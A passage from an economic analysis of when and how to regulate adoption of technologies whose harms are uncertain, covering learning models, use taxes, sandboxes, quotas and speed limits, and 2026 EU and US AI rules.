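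If people are patient, not too optimistic at the start and numerous enough to learn a lot from one another, then for a period only some of those who could adopt do so. During this period, consumers must be indifferent between adopting now and waiting a little longer. By waiting, they lose the discount rate times the product's expected payoff, which is 1 − 2µ, but they might see a breakdown in time to avoid a bad product. At µ = 20% and a discount rate of 4%, the two balance if a bad product would break down at a rate of 12% a year. At µ = 10%, the expected payoff is higher and a breakdown less likely, so the rate has to be 32%. Adoption must therefore speed up as µ falls to keep the remaining consumers indifferent. Once too few consumers are left to generate that much evidence, they all adopt at the first chance and growth tapers off. The result is an S-shaped curve, even though the consumers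 are all alike.

Suppose new review sites double the evidence from each adopter. If adopters are the only source of evidence, half as many are then enough to keep the others waiting. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. Once there is a period of partial adoption, more opportunity to learn from others doesn't benefit consumers on average, and it slows the spread of good and bad products alike. If consumers could coordinate, more opportunity to learn would bring them close to what they would get by knowing the truth from the start. Without coordination, they start adopting too late and, if there is a period of partial adoption, too few adopt at first.

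If people learn from breakthroughs that show a product is good, rather than from breakdowns that show it is bad, consumers either all adopt when they can or all wait. Someone ready to adopt has no reason to wait for a breakthrough, because it would only make them more willing. The harms in this report resemble breakdowns, which give people a stronger incentive to wait.

Laiho and colleagues, whose planner expands adoption step by step, also worked out what happens without a planner. Each person weighs the value of waiting for more evidence but ignores the value to others of the evidence their own adoption would produce. Each person behaves as if no one else will ever adopt, because people with less to gain will adopt only when that person would want to adopt anyway.

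In one of their numerical illustrations, the person halfway down the queue gains 0.5 from a good technology and loses 0.5 from a bad one. If nobody could learn, this person would adopt whenever µ, the probability that the technology is bad, was below 50%, but in the market they wait until it is below 8%. The planner always requires less confidence before adoption than people in the market do. As the evidence from each adopter becomes more precise, learning under the planner becomes arbitrarily fast, while in the market it stays slow because nobody wants to go first.

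If the technology turns out to be harmful, the planner's bolder policy tends to leave more people stuck with it than the market would. The planner accepts this because the same policy reveals sooner whether the technology is harmful and brings a good technology to everyone earlier.

Some evidence from farming fits the theory. Frick and Ishii cite Bandiera and Rasul's study in Mozambique, where farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to try it at first. They also cite Munshi's work in India. Rice growers, whose plots vary so much that a neighbour's results are less informative, were more likely to experiment than wheat growers. In both cases, a failed trial mostly hurt the farmer who ran it. Users have much less reason to wait and watch when a technology's harm falls on strangers.

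### Which force wins

The two-period example can include both forces if a firm bears only part of the damage from its use. With irreversible use and µ = 30%, ignoring harm to others and ignoring the value of evidence cancel out when firms bear about 84% of the damage, and the market starts at the planner's 59%. The market adopts too slowly if firms bear more than that and too fast if they bear less. Below about 74%, everybody adopts at once. The share at which the two effects cancel out is 92% at µ = 25% and 77% at µ = 35%. If use can stop, it is 68%.

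These percentages come from one simple example, but the bias towards adopting too fast probably holds more widely. Free-riding can only slow firms that expect to bear the harm themselves. Where most of the harm would fall on others, as with disinformation or a catastrophe, a firm gains little by letting someone else go first. Free-riding should matter more for a hospital or a manufacturer that buys an unproven system and would suffer most of the losses if it failed.

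Whether markets adopt too fast or too slowly also depends on how evidence of harm arrives. If time alone reveals the harm, one person's use doesn't benefit anyone else, and only the pressures to adopt too fast remain. If use reveals it, the market can be too slow, especially at values of µ where a single user expects to lose but society would gain from the trial.

A race overrides the incentive to free-ride on others' experience, because a player who comes second gains nothing from knowing whether the technology was safe. But racing and free-riding can affect different groups at the same time. Developers may release models too early in order to beat their competitors, while businesses that could use those models wait to see how others fare. A single adoption rate for the economy doesn't show this difference, and slowing both groups would correct the developers' mistake but worsen the businesses'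 mistake.

Free-riding is weaker if a few large players do most of the adopting. In models that Laiho and colleagues cite, a monopolist takes account of the evidence its early customers produce, because it profits from later sales. Competition between sellers can even push adoption too high. Frick and Ishii cite a model by Bergemann and Välimäki in which a new seller competes with an established one, buyers can switch back, and the new product initially sells more than is best for society.

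Finally, people can free-ride only on results they can see. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) reviews models in which participants cannot see one another's results, and in some of these models they experiment too much instead of too little. When a company keeps its failures secret, others learn nothing by waiting and may repeat a trial that has already gone badly.

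## Taxes, sandboxes and speed limits

Regulators can slow adoption in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the regulator has to know. A separate tax for each sector can make the market follow the planner's path exactly, but the regulator must estimate the damage in every sector. A cap on scale requires the regulator to know much less about firms, but it gives up some of the benefits.

### A tax for each sector

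Acemoglu and Lensman correct firms' haste with a use tax, a charge on using the new technology before any disaster. In each sector the yearly tax is

µλη(δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN).

As before, µλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology, and the rest of the expression is the discounted value of the damage that would then fall on other people. A firm that pays this tax weighs the same total loss as the planner, so it adopts on the planner's date.

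In the earlier example, the sector's damage would be four times its output, and the firm would bear half of it. With the new technology growing at 2.6% a year, the damage to others is worth 2/0.014, or 143 years of the sector's output. The chance of getting stuck starts at 0.5% a year, so the tax starts at 71% of output. By year 30 the chance has fallen to 0.13% and the tax to 19%.

In year 40 the new technology's lead is worth 21.3% of its output. The firm expects to lose 9.1% from its share of the risk and pays 11.7% in tax, so adoption has just become worthwhile.

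The tax always shrinks as a share of output as µ falls, but it can grow in money terms because the potential damage grows with the technology. According to Proposition 7, the money tax fades to zero only if λ, the rate at which a harmful technology's harm becomes apparent, exceeds gN. In the baseline, λ is 5% and the money tax fades. If a disaster took 50 years on average to arrive, λ would be 2% and the money tax would grow forever, even as its share of output fell from 29% at the start to 12% in year 50. For values of λ between 2% and 5%, the money tax can rise and then fall. With an average wait of 33 years, it peaks around year 16.

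The formula is very sensitive to the growth rate, gN. If gN is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the starting tax in the same sector rises sevenfold, to five times output. A regulator could hardly defend either figure, because choosing between them requires forecasting the technology's growth into the distant future.

A tax that firms pay only after a disaster would have the same effect on their earlier decisions, if they expected the government to collect it. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that they would. After a disaster, every firm that can stop using the technology does so anyway, so the tax changes nobody's behaviour and the government has little reason to collect it. This argument does not apply to a firm that profits from a harmful technology, because a tax or ban after the disaster would change what it does. The use tax alone would not be enough, because it ends when the disaster strikes.

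### One tax for every sector

A regulator who cannot set hundreds of separate rates might charge every sector the same tax. Every firm then waits longer, but firms with lower private damages still find the technology worthwhile sooner and adopt it first. If the technology suits all sectors equally well and they are equally likely to get stuck with it, one tax can therefore reproduce the planner's choices only if sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages (Proposition 8).

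In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, private damages are the square root of social damages, so the condition holds. The right single tax at any date equals the tax that the sector-by-sector formula gives for the sector the planner is about to admit. The next table compares it with the tax for the sector above, whose social damages of 4 and private damages of 2 also fit the square-root rule. Both taxes are shares of the new technology's output.

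| Year | Tax for the sector with damages of 4 and 2 | Single tax for all sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0 |
| 20 | 30% | 1% |
| 30 | 19% | 7% |
| 40 | 12% | 12% |
| 43 | 10% | 14% |

The tax for each sector falls over time, while a single tax on all sectors rises until every sector has adopted. The single tax starts at zero because the least dangerous firms bear all the damage they cause, and it rises because adoption reaches sectors where firms ignore more of the harm. A regulator who started with a high single tax and lowered it as confidence grew would therefore hold back the safest sectors for no reason.

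A single tax fails when the firms that do the most harm bear the least of it. The platform from the previous section would do damage of 5 and bear 1.2, while the second sector would do damage of 2 and bear all of it. The planner would admit the platform 14 years after the second sector, but under any single tax the platform adopts first. If the two are the same size, the best single tax keeps both out until about year 37 and then lets both in. The platform still adopts more than five years too early, and the second sector more than eight years too late.

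In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman give the general rule for this second-best tax. The regulator treats each firm as if it would cause the average social damage of all firms with the same private damage. If that average rises with private damage, the tax can still let sectors in gradually. If it falls, the best single tax keeps everyone out until one date and then lets everyone in.

### A sandbox with a waiting time

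A regulatory sandbox, in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense, lets sectors below some level of social damage adopt whenever they like and bars the others until a set date. In the example above, a regulator who lets the second sector adopt at any time and bars the platform until year 43 reproduces the planner's choices exactly. The regulator needs to know roughly how much damage each sector would do to society, but not how much of it the firms would bear.

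Proposition 9 shows that some sandbox beats an unregulated market whenever every firm bears less than the full damage it causes. The regulator can bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until slightly after the first of their firms wants to. Because that firm ignores some of the harm, society would still lose from adoption when the firm first wants it, so a slightly longer wait is a gain. A permanent ban is never best in this model, because the risk keeps falling and the technology keeps improving.

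If all the barred firms would adopt as soon as they could, the best wait ends when the planner would admit a sector with the average damage of the barred group. This is a compromise, since the planner would admit the less dangerous sectors in the group earlier and the more dangerous ones later. Raising the damage level at which the bar begins makes the best wait longer, because the sectors that remain barred are more dangerous on average.

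In the square-root illustration, the best sandbox lets sectors adopt freely if their damage would be below about 2.25 times their output, and bars the rest until year 38. It removes about 85% of the loss that the unregulated market causes. A pause for every sector until year 35 removes a little over half. A correct single tax would remove all of it, but a regulator would have to keep adjusting the tax for 25 years, whereas a sandbox requires the regulator to set only two numbers. Without regulation, society loses only a few per cent of the possible gain in this illustration because firms adopt too early.

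Acemoglu and Lensman find that a tax and a sandbox together do better than either alone. The sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt, and the tax can then spread out adoption among the sectors that are free to choose.

### When firms know more than the regulator

These rules assume that the firm and the regulator hold the same µ. But a company that builds a technology usually learns about its dangers first, and it has reasons to keep what it learns to itself. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) asked what a regulator should do when it doesn't even know how much the firm can learn.

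In their model, a firm increases the scale of a technology, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and cannot reverse the process. As it does so, it learns whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. At any given level of confidence, the firm would go further than the regulator would. The regulator sets a schedule of charges based on scale, and judges each schedule by its worst possible result across all the ways the firm might learn.

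The best schedule by this standard is a fixed fee, no further tax on development up to a quota, and a prohibitive penalty beyond it. The fee equals the profit the firm would expect if it learned nothing, which is the most the regulator can charge without risking that the firm stays out.

This example shows why a quota can give a better guarantee than a tax on scale. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% and the firm can choose any scale up to 100. A safe technology brings society 1 per unit of scale, all of which goes to the firm. A harmful one costs the firm 2 per unit, and at scale l it also does l²/60 of damage to others. A regulator with no further information would choose a scale of 10. The table gives society's expected gain under four rules, counting tax payments as transfers from the firm to everyone else. In the second and third columns, the firm learns before it starts either that the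 technology is harmful or that the chance of harm is lower than it thought.

| Rule | Firm learns nothing | Harm proved, or chance falls to 25% | Harm proved, or chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −40 | −15.6 | 56.5 |
| Tax of 0.15 per unit | 0 | −15.6 | 56.5 |
| Tax of 0.4 per unit | 0 | 0 | 56.5 |
| Quota of 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

The middle column shows the case that worries Koh and Sanguanmoo, which they call weak optimism. At 25% the firm is confident enough to expand to the full 100, even after paying a tax of 0.15, but the regulator would stop it at 30. The quota prevents the firm from going further. If the firm discovers harm, it stops voluntarily, because it bears some of the loss and the rule doesn't reward it for continuing.

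The last column shows how much the guarantee can reduce the gain. If the firm has good evidence of safety, the quota gives up about nine tenths of the possible gain, and a tax of 0.4 does much better. The quota is still better by the worst-case standard, because its worst result in the table is 0.5 and the tax's is 0. Many regulators would reasonably choose the tax if scale could never exceed 100. The case for the quota is stronger when nothing else limits scale. If the firm could expand to 1,000 and put the chance of harm at 15%, it would pay the tax of 0.4 and expand all the way to 1,000, for an expected loss to society of 1,950.

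Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a quota the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. It arises when the only news the firm gets is occasional bad news, and each period without any makes it just confident enough to continue. In one of their examples, the chance that a harmful technology is still growing shrinks exponentially with scale, while the harm to society grows exponentially. If each extra unit of scale cuts that chance to 14% of what it was and multiplies the harm by 20, the expected harm nearly triples with every unit. A long period without bad news followed by a rare catastrophe is a plausible pattern for engineered pathogens or financial crashes.

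Making firms pay for harm afterwards solves only part of the problem, because a firm can't pay more than it has. In an appendix example where the damage to others grows with the square of scale, liability gives the firm the right incentives only up to a certain scale. Quadrupling the largest payment a court can collect doubles that scale.

A fixed quota suits a regulator who learns nothing, but if the regulator learns too, the best rule by the same standard is a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs. With the figures above, and ignoring anything the regulator expects to learn later, the quota would rise from 10 to 30 if µ fell from 30% to 25%, and to 60 if it fell to 20%. In their 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive sandbox and say that it outperforms a broad class of other robust rules, whatever the firm knows or wants.

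### Speed limits

A quota that depends only on scale ignores what can be learned as time passes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. Knowledge in their model depends on both the scale the technology has reached and the date, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The two kinds of evidence may also interact. A side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time, and a late discovery might change how earlier test results should be interpreted.

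The regulator uses only its own information to work out what scale it would choose at each date if it ran the firm itself, and sets that scale as the speed limit. The firm pays nothing at or below the limit and a prohibitive penalty above it. The limit never falls, because the model treats scale as irreversible, but it may stop rising after bad news.

The earlier figures give a speed limit if we treat the gains and losses as yearly amounts. Suppose that if the technology is harmful, evidence of the harm emerges at a rate of 5% a year, regardless of how widely the technology is used, and that the discount rate is 4%. The regulator then gains by waiting for evidence, so it allows no use at first.

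| Year without a disaster | Chance of harm, µ | Speed limit on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 13 | 18% | 0 |
| 20 | 14% | 25 |
| 27 | 10% | 60 |
| 33 | 8% | 100 |

A firm with the same information and no speed limit would also wait about 13 years, because it would bear some of the loss from getting stuck. It would then expand to 100 at once, because its own expected loss per unit is the same at any scale. The damage to others grows faster than scale, so the limit spreads the expansion over about twenty years. If the regulator learned nothing from waiting or use, the limit would be 10 from the first day and never change.

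Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever else the firm learns and however strongly it favours expansion. If the firm knows exactly what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator steering the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit never does worse, though this is harder to prove. The firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, which it does when it has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Because the firm is keener on expansion than the regulator, any reason that makes it hold back would also be enough for the regulator.

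Their theorems concern learning alone, but they say that the results carry over to the case where waiting also buys time to develop remedies.

### A rule the regulator would keep

A speed limit that lasts for decades works only if the regulator sticks to it. Economists call a plan time-consistent if the planner still wants to carry out the rest of it at every later point. In *Technology Speed Limits*, a rule fails this test if, at some point, another rule would do at least as well in every case the regulator still considers possible and better in some.

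A rule can fail because a firm that expects the regulator to relent stops early or pushes ahead to influence the next rule. It can also fail because the regulator learns enough to rule out a danger that justified part of the original design, or because expansion changes what the regulator wants to do next.

The second theorem states that the speed limit is the only rule that passes this test and also gives the best guarantee against every kind of learning and preference. The proof assumes a finite number of possible scales. Other rules give the same guarantee, but they all contain the same limit and differ in the payments below it. Suppose a regulator promises a subsidy to firms that reach the limit. Once a firm is halfway there, the regulator would prefer to cancel the subsidy so that the firm feels free to stop if it finds something alarming. Firms would foresee the cancellation. The speed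 limit avoids this problem because it has no payments below the limit for the regulator to cancel.

This result applies to a regulator whose goals stay the same. It does not account for lobbying or a new government with different priorities, and either could matter more over twenty years than the incentives in the model.

### What the speed limit assumes

In the model, a technology either gets better for society with every increase in scale or gets worse with every increase. The model leaves out technologies that are useful in moderation but harmful when everyone depends on them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper extends the fixed quota to more than two possibilities, but its exact description of the worst case holds only for two.

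The case for a speed limit also assumes that use cannot be scaled back. If a firm could withdraw a harmful technology quickly and completely, early use would carry less risk, and the planner in Gans's reversible case would start with full use instead of a cap. The speed limit therefore suits training powerful models, whose methods nobody can unlearn, better than running a service that a company can switch off.

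The guarantee assumes that firms rank outcomes in the same order as the regulator. They may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure, but whatever is worse for society must be worse for them. A platform that profits from a harmful technology breaks this assumption, though the consequence is fairly mild. If the platform earns more at a larger scale whether or not the technology is harmful, it always expands to the limit, and society gets what the regulator could have achieved alone, with no benefit from the platform's private knowledge. The guarantee would fail if a firm held back on learning that the technology is safe and expanded on learning that it is harmful, for example because the firm sells protection against the harm.

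The model has one firm, so it leaves out racing and free-riding. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and enforce the cap. And the theorems establish the form of the rule without fixing its level. A regulator who starts with the wrong µ, or misjudges how fast damage grows with scale, will put the limit in the wrong place. (Disagreement over µ between firms and the regulator can also upset taxes, and can favour approval in stages.)

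Koh and Sanguanmoo admit that the level is hard to judge even afterwards. They consider the 2023 call to pause AI training premature in hindsight, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their view depends mainly on this learning by doing. If only the passage of time revealed harm, at Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline rate, three years without significant harm would lower µ only from 20% to 18%.

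### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by intended use and places heavier duties on high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as a foundation for this approach, and say regulators should update the rules as the technology improves and evidence arrives. The Act matches their results only loosely. A high-risk system can go on sale as soon as it meets the requirements, so the duties work more like a use tax than a waiting time. They raise the cost of adoption in dangerous sectors, but nobody calculated them from the expected harm to others.

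The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force three days after its publication on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and says the EU postponed parts of the Act to ensure that the necessary standards are in place first. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

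In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the tax on a given sector is heaviest at the start, when people know least about the risk. The postponement does the opposite by giving high-risk uses the lightest rules in the early years. This could still be sensible if firms cannot comply without the standards, but the new dates were set for reasons of administrative readiness. An adaptive rule would move its dates when the evidence about harm changed.

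The amendment also bans more practices. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes two new paragraphs in the Act's list of prohibited uses. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox has no permanent bans, since the barred sectors are eventually allowed to adopt, but their argument concerns technologies whose harm is uncertain. If a use is certain to be harmful, there is nothing to learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also remark that if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption of the technology in general may become best, so a narrow ban can complement lighter regulation elsewhere.

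The Act uses the word "sandbox" differently from either model, to mean a supervised programme in which companies develop and test systems before selling them. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite such programmes as a practical counterpart of their rule, and note that by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had tried some form of sandbox for financial technology. But their guarantee depends on the hard limit, and the EU's sandboxes don't limit how fast a product spreads. They help regulators learn, but a company that leaves one and meets the ordinary requirements can sell to as many customers as it likes.

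The amendment expands access to sandboxes at EU level but lets national ones start later. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports new sandboxes and stronger enforcement powers for the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* reports that wider access to sandboxes and real-world testing starts on 2 August 2026. But under the provisional agreement described in FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, member states have an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up their first national sandbox. If harm shows mainly through use, the delay leaves fewer supervised settings in which to find it that year.

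The United States has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government may examine the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An article in *Lawfare* calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

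Waiting thirty days would accomplish almost nothing by itself. At Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline rate, a month without a disaster lowers µ from 20% to 19.9%. The review is worthwhile only if government testers can find in a month harms that would otherwise take years to appear. If they had a 50% chance of exposing a harmful model, a clean result would lower µ from 20% to 11%.

The American arrangement acts mainly when a model is released, while a speed limit would continue to apply as the number of users grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit also changes only when the regulator's beliefs about safety change. Nobody outside the government can check whether its decisions in June followed that rule, because the criteria for withdrawing and restoring the models are not public. A company that does not know where the limit is may hold back a safe model or spend heavily on one that the government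 then blocks.

Mistakes of this kind are one reason to revise rules as evidence arrives. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a kind of technology, with its own benefits and harms. On that view, a regulator should watch the effects of a speed limit as closely as those of the technology it limits.

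## When the risk is misjudged

So far, the planner's µ has been the probability that the evidence justified. A prior can be wrong even though any single technology either is harmful or isn't. If 20 of every 100 technologies that look like this one turn out to be harmful, a planner who starts at 5% is too hopeful, and one who starts at 40% is too fearful. How much the mistake matters depends mostly on whether the planner's choices reveal the evidence that would correct it.

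### A wrong start when time reveals the harm

When a planner learns by waiting, Bayes' rule lowers the log odds of harm by exactly λ for each year without a disaster, whatever the prior. A wrong prior therefore puts the planner's beliefs a fixed number of years behind or ahead of a well-informed planner's. If λ is 5% a year, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline, a planner who starts at 40% has odds of 0.667, while the correct prior of 20% gives odds of 0.25. This planner needs ln(0.667/0.25)/0.05, or 19.6, years without a disaster to reach the belief that the well-informed planner started with. A planner who starts at 5% is 31 years ahead of the well-informed planner.

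The next table gives the resulting adoption dates, with every other baseline number unchanged.

| Starting µ | First use | Sector with average damage | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 7 | year 18 | year 24 |
| 20% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 40% | year 28 | year 48 | year 57 |

Adoption dates change less than beliefs about the risk do. The technology keeps improving while a more fearful planner waits, and its larger lead offsets part of the extra risk the planner perceives.

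Years without a disaster never bring the two planners' estimates together in the way that matters for adoption. After 40 such years, the hopeful planner puts the chance of harm at 0.7% and the fearful one at 8.3%, still twelve times as high. Only a disaster would make them agree, by moving both estimates to 100% at once.

Even so, misjudging the risk loses a fairly small share of the possible gain, though underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose the correct starting estimate is 20%, and consider the sector with average damage. A planner who starts at 5% adopts 17 years early and loses about 12% of the gain. A planner who errs in the other direction by the same factor in odds starts at 54%, adopts 22 years late and loses about 8%.

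The planner may also be wrong about λ, and that error grows every year. Suppose a harmful technology takes 100 years on average to show its harm and the planner thinks it takes 20. After 40 years without a disaster, the planner's µ has fallen from 20% to 3.3%, when it should be 14%. The planner is too reassured by the absence of a disaster but also expects one too soon, and these errors partly cancel out. The planner puts the risk at 0.16% a year when it is really 0.14%, and full adoption comes in about year 43 either way. The errors don't always offset each other this well. If the true average were 50 years, the planner would reach full adoption about eight years too soon.

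### The pessimist's trap

When a technology's harms can be learned only by using it, a wrong prior can last forever. In Gans's model, if µ, the planner's prior probability of harm, is too high for the planner to try the technology, the planner never gets evidence that could lower it.

The earlier two-period example, with a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, shows how unequal the losses are from overestimating and underestimating the risk. A pessimist believes that the chance of harm is 50% when it is 20%, and an optimist believes that it is 20% when it is 50%. The pessimist doesn't adopt the technology. The optimist adopts it everywhere and learns within one period whether it is harmful. The table shows how much each loses compared with the best choice at the correct µ.

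| | Use can stop | Use cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken pessimist (believes 50%, right figure 20%) | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Mistaken optimist (believes 20%, right figure 50%) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If use can be stopped, an optimist loses almost nothing, because they abandon a harmful technology after one bad period and keep a safe one. A pessimist loses all the benefits the technology could have brought. If use cannot be stopped, the optimist still finds out at once whether the technology is harmful but cannot act on it, so optimism leads to the larger loss.

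Milder optimism does less damage. If use is irreversible, a planner who puts the risk at 30% when the right figure is 50% starts with 59% of the economy and expands only if no harm appears. This loses 0.53 instead of 0.95. Partial adoption therefore gives some protection against the planner's misjudgement, although Gans derived it for a planner whose µ is correct.

An optimist's mistake is also easier to see than a pessimist's, because it puts a harmful technology into use, while excessive caution leaves nothing to observe. A regulator who reviews past decisions will therefore find many more mistakes of optimism and may conclude that caution has an excellent record.

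A pessimist can escape the trap if somebody else uses the technology. If a neighbouring country adopts it everywhere and no harm appears, the pessimist's µ falls to zero without any risk at home. Watching and waiting, which slows adoption in a market, can therefore correct a regulator's mistaken fear, provided the neighbour publishes its results and the harm would be much the same in both countries.

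Trials on very few people can also correct a misjudged risk if, contrary to Gans's assumption, the earliest users provide the most information. Even a very pessimistic planner should then allow such trials.

### How many people should test it

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make this assumption about early users and add a developer who expects less harm than the rest of society does. In the first of their model's two periods, the developer can release an algorithm to everyone, to a limited group (a "beta test"), or to nobody. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw it, so use can stop, as in Gans's reversible case.

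The algorithm may harm its own users, for instance by manipulating them into bad decisions. It may also harm everyone else in proportion to the number of users, as when automated social media distorts an election. The developer charges users the most they will pay and bears either none of the harm to others or as much as one household does.

Write n for the number of testers. A test gives information with probability

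(n/κ)^a,

where κ is the number of testers that makes information certain and a is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper writes α for a, a letter that already stands for productivity here.) Because a is below 1, the earliest testers add the most. If κ is 20% of the population and a is 0.5, a test on 1.25% of people has a 25% chance of giving information, and a test on 5% has a 50% chance.

If the expected benefit of the algorithm exceeds its expected harm, the planner releases it to everyone at once. Otherwise each tester brings an expected loss now, and the test is worthwhile only for what it may teach. Let R be the ratio of benefit to cost. The benefit is the expected second-period gain per person from being able to release the algorithm only if the test goes well, and the cost is the expected first-period loss per tester, each weighted by the importance of its period. With the population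 set to 1, the planner chooses n to make

R(n/κ)^a − n

as large as possible. An extra tester is worth adding until the extra information is worth exactly the extra loss, which gives

n = κ(aR/κ)^(1/(1−a)),

or κ if the formula gives more than κ. With a at 0.5 and κ at 0.2, this reduces to n = R²/0.8. A planner with a ratio of 0.1 tests on 1.25% of people. A developer with a ratio of 0.3 tests on 11%. The developer's ratio is three times as high, and its test nine times as large.

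In the model, the developer's ratio is higher for two separate reasons. The developer leaves out most of the harm to others, and it believes that harm is less likely or less severe than society does. A developer that bore none of the harm would skip the test and release the algorithm to everyone who would pay for it.

The formula never gives zero, so even a pessimistic planner in this model does some testing and could learn that the pessimism was mistaken. But the chance of that can be small. A planner with a ratio of 0.01 would test on about one person in 8,000, with a 2.5% chance of learning anything.

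Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its social risks. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a test of this kind. The release is evidence that a developer may choose to test, but not that the test was as small as a regulator would have wanted.

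### Why the builder is usually the optimist

Guerreiro and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that every developer is at least as optimistic as society. Selection makes this plausible, because people who think a technology is likely to be disastrous tend not to build it, and among those who do, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger releases it first. Suppose ten developers could release the same system, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 65%, even though on average nine of the ten would not make this mistake.

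A developer may also be confident because it knows something. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, the firm learns more than the regulator does, so its willingness to expand is partly evidence that expansion is safe. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume dogmatic beliefs. The developer and regulator have the same information, disagree about what it implies, and do not change their minds when they learn that they disagree. Only confidence that rests on knowledge deserves any deference, so a regulator would like to know which kind a developer has.

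### Why taxes fail when beliefs differ

If the regulator and developer share the same beliefs, a charge equal to the harm done to others leads the developer to make the choices society would make. If they disagree, the developer's choices can differ from society's, and how they differ depends on which of the two ways of charging is used.

A tax on realised harm can fail to deter a developer who underestimates the risk. In the running example, suppose all the damage of 3 per user falls on other people, and society puts the chance of harm at 50% but the developer puts it at 10%. If the tax equals the damage, the developer expects to pay 0.3 per user and earn 1, so it releases the technology, and society expects to lose 0.5 per user. The tax would have to exceed 10 per user to stop this developer, and 50 to stop one who puts the chance at 2%. No tax on realised harm would deter a developer who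 is certain that there will be none.

The developer also cannot pay such sums if it can lose no more than it has earned. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's revenue, which here would be 1 per user. With this cap, a tax on realised harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

A tax on expected harm does better, because the regulator collects it in advance and calculates it from its own beliefs. If the regulator puts the risk at 50%, the tax is 1.5 per user, so a developer that earns 1 per user will not release the algorithm, however safe it thinks the algorithm is. The tax still needs two corrections that depend on the developer's beliefs. If the developer bears part of the harm itself, the tax must make up for its underestimate of that part. And in the first period, an optimistic developer overrates the value of testing because it is too sure that the test will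 go well and allow a profitable release. If society gives the test an even chance of a good result and the developer gives it 90%, the developer's ratio is 1.8 times the planner's even after it pays the basic tax. In the earlier example, this raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.18, and the test covers 4% of people instead of 1.25%.

The regulator could correct this if it knew the developer's beliefs, but a developer who is asked has an incentive to pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay a smaller correction. With a single rate per user, the regulator does best to set it for the average developer, but then some developers test on too many people and others on too few. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gans in which taxes on expected harm achieve the best outcome, but that paper's model does not include privately held beliefs.

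A simple tax gets only the size of the test wrong. In the second period, it works well even with hidden beliefs. The regulator charges nothing if it judges the algorithm beneficial and takes all the revenue if it does not, so every developer does what the regulator wants.

### Approval in two stages

As a remedy, Guerreiro and colleagues propose a cap. In the first stage, the regulator either permits full release or limits it to a test of the size given by the planner's formula. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw.

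A cap requires no knowledge of what the developer thinks. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the planner's, so each one tests up to the cap. In the example, all of them test on 1.25% of people, whether they would have chosen 2% or 20%. A tax could produce the same result only if it jumped suddenly, for example by confiscating all revenue from any developer that departs from the right number, which would effectively make it a cap.

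Two-stage approval still works in two cases where taxes fail. The first is when developers can lose no more than their revenue, because approval does not rely on the threat of payment to deter them. The second is when users misjudge the harm to themselves. Users who foresee the harm will pay less, which restrains the developer. If the algorithm is worth 1 to a user and does that user 0.4 of expected harm, a developer can charge 0.6 to someone who foresees the harm and 1 to someone who doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues have in mind people who rely on language models and neglect the effect on their memory and thinking. This neglect widens the gap between what the developer does and what is best for society, but the regulator counts the harm to users when it sets the cap.

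A cap cannot make a developer test on more people. If a developer were more worried than the regulator, it would test on fewer people than the regulator wanted, or on none, and the evidence would not be gathered. The model rules this out by assumption.

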